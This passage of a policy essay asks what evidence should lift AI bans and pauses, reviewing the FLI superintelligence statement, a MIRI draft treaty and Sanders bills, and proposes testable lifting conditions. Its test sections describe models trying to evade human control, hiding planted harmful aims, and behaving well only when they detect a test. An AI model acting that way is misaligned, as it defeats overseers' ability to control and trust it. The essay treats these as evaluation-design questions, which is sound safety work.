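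The change did not visibly cost MIRI money. Its December 2025 fundraiser was the largest in its history, and 195 of the roughly 350 donors were new. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, which nobody has published for anti-nuclear groups. But MIRI had moved towards more alarm while the public was also becoming more worried, so its success doesn't show that a group could move towards less alarm without losing money.

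Leahy went from building and releasing language models to seeking a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and organized a statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence in October 2025. In between, companies trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. Under the rule used earlier for reactors, less than four years without a catastrophe shows only that the chance of one is below about 80 percent a year. Nobody doubted that, so this record is weak grounds for criticizing the institute for ignoring good news.

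Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and then started his own AI company. He never attributed the change to new evidence of safety, so it is hard to count it as a revision of that kind.

Individuals have moved more clearly towards optimism. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who signed the letter, told Fortune in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic because of a safer design his non-profit was working on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had led a widely read forecast in which AI might destroy humanity within a few years, said in late 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than forecast and moved his expected date back to around 2030. Neither concluded that the danger had passed. No organization that asks for a halt is known to have dropped its demand because AI turned out safer than expected.

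## What would show that an AI restriction should be lifted

AI safety organizations have not yet had to respond to strong evidence that general AI is safe, so nobody knows how they would. But anyone can check whether the people who want an AI restriction have said what would end it. The Sierra Club opposed new reactors "pending" solutions to several problems but never said who would decide when those problems were solved. A condition for lifting an AI restriction needs to state who will judge whether it has been met, what they will measure, and what happens if they disagree.

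### Lifting conditions in current proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. They don't specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met or how to measure them.

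Public support is the easier of these conditions to measure. The blogger Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organizers' own polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent preferred the status quo. A similar poll could measure support for lifting the ban, but someone would first have to choose the wording and the percentage required.

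Scientific consensus on safety is harder to establish, because people can disagree about what counts as consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If that share fell to 5 percent, some people would call it a consensus, while others would point out that one expert in twenty still saw a serious risk of catastrophe. They would also argue about whom to survey, since many experts work for AI companies and some of the best-known critics advise campaign groups. The ban would stay in place until these disputes were settled.

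A paper by Scher and colleagues at MIRI contains a draft treaty that would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Some well-known 2025 models were already above that limit. The researchers suggest that the restrictions might end once alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue the aims people intend, has a "years-long track record" of success. Other possible conditions they mention are a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI carefully. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

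These suggestions are in the researchers' discussion, not in the treaty itself, which has unlimited duration. The treaty leaves the decision to a council that at first consists of the United States and China. The council makes all important decisions by consensus, so the restriction stays if the two disagree. Either government could therefore keep it in place for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting time to catch up in AI.

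The draft also makes the limits easier to tighten than to loosen. The head of the treaty's technical body can change them immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. A proposal to relax them because the evidence had improved could not use this faster procedure. This resembles the regulatory ratchet that Heninger described in the American nuclear industry, although the draft requires a review conference every three years. A country that thought the evidence was good enough could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

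The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar sets a condition for ending its pause on AI that is easier to check. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause covers systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations, and that it ends when a new federal department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Meeting this condition would show that the regulator is ready, but not that AI is safe. A president could also end the pause sooner by rushing out weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

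After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would set the standard for judging those plans in rules that have not yet been written.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets no condition for lifting its ban on superintelligence, and the ban may be much broader than its name suggests. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Taken literally, that covers general AI, so the permanent ban could apply to many of the systems that the department is supposed to license.

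Sanders had introduced another moratorium in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to review AI products for safety, prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth, and keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Even perfect evidence that AI was controllable would satisfy only a small part of these conditions. They resemble the Sierra Club's demand for policies against economic growth, which no improvement in reactors could have met. In practice the conditions would not be binding, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them.

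*How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, comes closest to offering a testable standard. It proposes that independent assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government set a maximum, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month. The forecasters consider this the best kind of rule but warn that it would take time to prepare and could be hard to carry out competently. A monthly figure can also mislead, because a 1 percent risk every month adds up to about 11 percent in a year and 45 percent in five years.

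### The missing record

Banned AI systems would build up no safety record, unlike existing reactors, which kept operating during the stagnation. Narrower systems would still run, but their record would provide little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 narrow systems run for ten years without one. That is 10,000 system-years, so by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for reactors, one can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of a catastrophe is below 3 in 10,000 per system-year. Across 1,000 systems, that limit allows up to 0.3 expected catastrophes a year, or about a 26 percent chance of at least one. Running 100,000 systems for the same ten years would give the same 26 percent, because the extra systems add as much exposure as evidence. Lowering the limit for the whole world to 1 percent a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

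Even this assumes that the banned systems would behave like the permitted ones. A program that predicts protein shapes can't plan an escape from human control, so its safety record, however long, would show almost nothing about the safety of a system that could.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep using existing AI models under supervision. That use would build up an operating record, much as running the old reactors did, and the record could help show whether slightly more capable models were safe. A law that switched off every general system would also stop this evidence from accumulating.

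### What else could count as evidence

Testers can run the same trial on an AI model thousands of times in a day, which they can't do with a reactor. If a model goes through 30,000 trials without trying to evade human control, it probably tries in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such trials. A reactor operator would need 30,000 reactor-years for an equally strong result. But realistic trials are hard to make. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test, and running more trials doesn't solve that problem.

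Understanding a model's internal workings could help, because an investigator might find a harmful aim that the model had hidden. Scher and colleagues say that researchers can sometimes connect features inside a model with particular behaviour, but that most of its machinery remains opaque. An explanation of one model may not apply to the next. Still, researchers can test this kind of evidence by having one team secretly train harmful aims into some models and another team try to find them.

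A formal guarantee is a computer-checkable proof that a system will never do a certain thing. Such proofs work well for narrow claims, such as that a program cannot send data outside its building. Nobody knows how to write "will not harm humanity" as a mathematical statement, because whether a system does harm depends on how people and the rest of the world respond to it. Proofs could therefore help contain an AI system, but a restriction that could be lifted only with a proof of general safety would probably be permanent.

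Supervised trials provide the most direct evidence. Drug companies try a new medicine on a few volunteers before they try it on thousands, and a regulator could similarly let one licensed laboratory train a slightly more capable system in an isolated facility. The draft treaty could allow this, since its technical body may authorize safety evaluations above the usual limit. The trial itself could cause the disaster that the restriction is meant to prevent, so the size of each step matters. Someone who thinks that even a small increase in ability could be fatal will reject a careful trial.

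Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is expressing his own views, argues for this kind of step-by-step approach. He wants standards that apply again at each new level of AI ability, and a realistic way to meet them. He thinks it's misleading to imagine a single pause during which researchers solve the problem once and for all.

### Rewriting "until proven safe"

Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations "until general AI is proven safe". A testable version would raise the limit in steps. The condition for the first step, to 10²⁶ operations, might look like this:

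| Part of the condition | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Temptation test | The most capable legal system goes through 30,000 realistic trials that tempt it to evade human control, and never tries to |
| Hidden-aims test | Investigators examine 120 models, 60 of which another team has secretly trained to have harmful aims. They find all 60 and wrongly accuse no more than 6 of the others |
| Risk estimate | The judges' median estimate of the chance that this step leads to human extinction is below 1 in 10,000 |
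| Judge | A public panel of nine, six of whom must agree. No member has worked for or taken money from an AI company, or a group that campaigned over the restriction, in the past five years |
| Date | 1 October 2029, and every two years after that |
| If the panel fails to decide | The legislature votes within 90 days |

By the 3/*n* rule, the hidden-aims test would show that investigators miss fewer than about 5 percent of models with hidden aims. The risk estimate is a matter of judgement, as it would be under any condition, because both tests examine existing systems and the decision is about one that doesn't exist yet. If any part fails, the limit stays where it is and the panel publishes which part failed and by how much.

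The panel would need technical staff. Senator Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program under the Secretary of Energy, and that program could run the tests. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme for AI developers. In one version, a single auditor evaluates several companies' models, and work resumes only after certain safety thresholds are met.

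An outside judge matters for companies as much as for campaigners. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. A company that judges its own promise can always decide that it is too early to stop, just as a campaign group can always decide that it is too early to lift a ban.

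The numbers in the table are only examples. Companies and campaigners would both dispute them, but they would have to do so before anyone knew the results.

### How the new condition could fail

Developers could game the official trials by training a system on similar ones until it behaved well only in such trials. The panel could reduce this risk by writing new trials after the developer had finished the system, and by checking whether the system behaved differently when it seemed to detect that it was being tested. Planted aims may also be easier to find than aims that develop by accident, so investigators could pass the hidden-aims test and still miss the accidental ones.

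The thresholds could be too low. Suppose a system handles a billion requests a day and one in a million gives it a real opportunity to evade control, which makes 1,000 opportunities a day. If the system took 1 in 10,000 of them, it would try to evade control about once every ten days. A result that justifies one more supervised training run would therefore not justify releasing the system to the public.

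The restriction could also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer who stayed under the 10²⁵ limit could reach a level that once required 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nearly the whole of the first step. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. A law without such restrictions would have to lower its limit regularly to remain equally strict.

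Finally, people could reinterpret the words. Opponents of AI might count a harmless software error as an attempt to evade control, and a company might dismiss a real attempt as an error. The panel could limit this by agreeing on a few hundred worked examples beforehand. But a government could still fire the panel's members, as President Trump fired a nuclear regulator in 2025, and appoint more compliant ones. Campaigners might also accept that a system had passed and then oppose it for a new reason, such as unemployment. They would be entitled to do that, but they should have to argue for a new restriction instead of keeping the old one in force.

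### Lifting too early and lifting too late

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in danger outweighs the harm from the delay. Carlsmith compares two ways of measuring that harm. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, so if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, each year of delay means losing 0.75 percent of everyone alive. For someone who cares instead about the survival of civilization, the harm is the chance that some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, happens during that year, which Carlsmith puts at roughly 0.1 percent. The previous section's assumption that AI would prevent 1 percent of deaths is much more modest, and it puts the loss from a year of delay at 0.0075 percent of people.

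Suppose the risk of extinction from lifting the restriction is 10 percent today and safety research halves it every year.

| Years waited | Remaining risk | Reduction from one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5 percentage points |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.16% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.005 |

If the restriction causes a loss of 0.75 percent a year, it should be lifted after three years. If the loss is 0.1 percent, it should be lifted after six years, and if it is 0.0075 percent, after ten, when the risk is about 1 in 10,000. People who fully agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree by years about when to lift a restriction, because they expect different benefits from AI or care about different things.

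The table also shows why the speed of progress matters. Carlsmith describes a 2026 analysis in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom finds that delays of more than a few years are rarely worthwhile, even if the initial risk is 99 percent, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations, so he would accept a longer delay. But he too warns against very high absolute standards, such as a formal proof or near-total consensus, that ignore what is lost by waiting. If research stalled with the risk still at 5 percent, the calculation would give no reason to keep waiting for it, but a sensible government would probably fund a different approach before accepting a 1 in 20 chance of extinction.

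Both analyses assume that everyone obeys the restriction. If a secret project were catching up, a careful project with a 1 in 1,000 risk might be better than a careless one with a 1 in 10 risk, and the panel would have to consider that. Scher and colleagues concede that governments might one day face this choice.

Because extinction is irreversible, it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence for lifting a restriction than for extending it. A panel that wrongly keeps the limit in 2029 can correct itself in 2031, but it may not get another chance if it wrongly raises the limit. If the risk of extinction from lifting is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. If AI prevented 1 percent of deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 deaths that it could have prevented. So even at this strict threshold, it would be worth waiting up to about 16 months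 longer to remove the remaining risk, but not ten years.

However, this argument depends on the panel being able to correct a mistaken delay. If a restriction has no review date and no conditions for lifting it, nobody has to look at the evidence again, and the harm from a mistake grows every year. The harm from not building reactors was mostly deaths from coal smoke, which few people connected with that decision.

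### Pressure to declare the conditions met

Some supporters of a restriction would object to publishing any test for lifting it. AI companies could make a lot of money by passing the test, so they would lobby the judges, hire away the examiners, and present every partial success as a pass. A government that wanted to win an AI race would do the same. A law that simply banned general AI would avoid this problem because it would have no test to corrupt.

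But the companies would lobby just as hard against a ban without conditions, and they would lobby politicians, who can repeal a law for any reason. A published threshold lets defenders of the restriction answer, for example, that the system evaded control in 12 trials out of 30,000 and the law allows none, when otherwise they could only say that they are still worried. Carlsmith adds that governments are less likely to adopt a restriction if it comes without a serious plan for approving safe systems.

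The objection applies more to a simple numerical test than to a mixture of tests and judgement. A panel can also publish the standard but keep the trials secret, as an examination board publishes a syllabus but not the questions. If experts learn that a threshold is wrong, the panel should be able to change it for the next review, but not for a review whose results it has already seen.

### What safety organizations could do now

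An AI safety organization can write down what would change its mind before any law is passed. It could start by dividing its case into separate claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this for the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One claim is that current techniques can reach superintelligence, which requires that ability keeps growing with computing power and data and that no barrier stops it. The case for an immediate treaty also requires that a treaty is the best way to prevent catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. The book argues these two claims far less fully.

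For each claim, the organization could name an observation that would weaken it and say by how much. For example, MIRI might say that if models trained with ten times as much computing power had barely improved by 2029, it would halve its estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2035. It could publish its estimates every year so outsiders could see whether good news ever lowered them.

The staff who assess the evidence should also be separate from those who campaign. The assessors could have their own director and the right to publish without the campaigners' approval, and a donor could guarantee their budget for five years whatever they found. A small group that can't afford this could pay an outsider to assess the evidence, as the British Friends of the Earth did before it softened its policy on existing reactors.

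A group could also promise its staff a year's pay if it closed because the danger had passed, and tell donors in advance which cause it would take up next. It should decline any seat on the panel that judges whether the condition for lifting the restriction has been met, but it could still contribute its expertise by sending the panel its hardest trials.

Groups could also be more careful about what they ask for. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, looks for policies on automated AI research that would be useful even if the danger proved unlikely, and that would not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. Public testing laboratories would meet both standards, while a ban with no condition for lifting it would probably meet neither.
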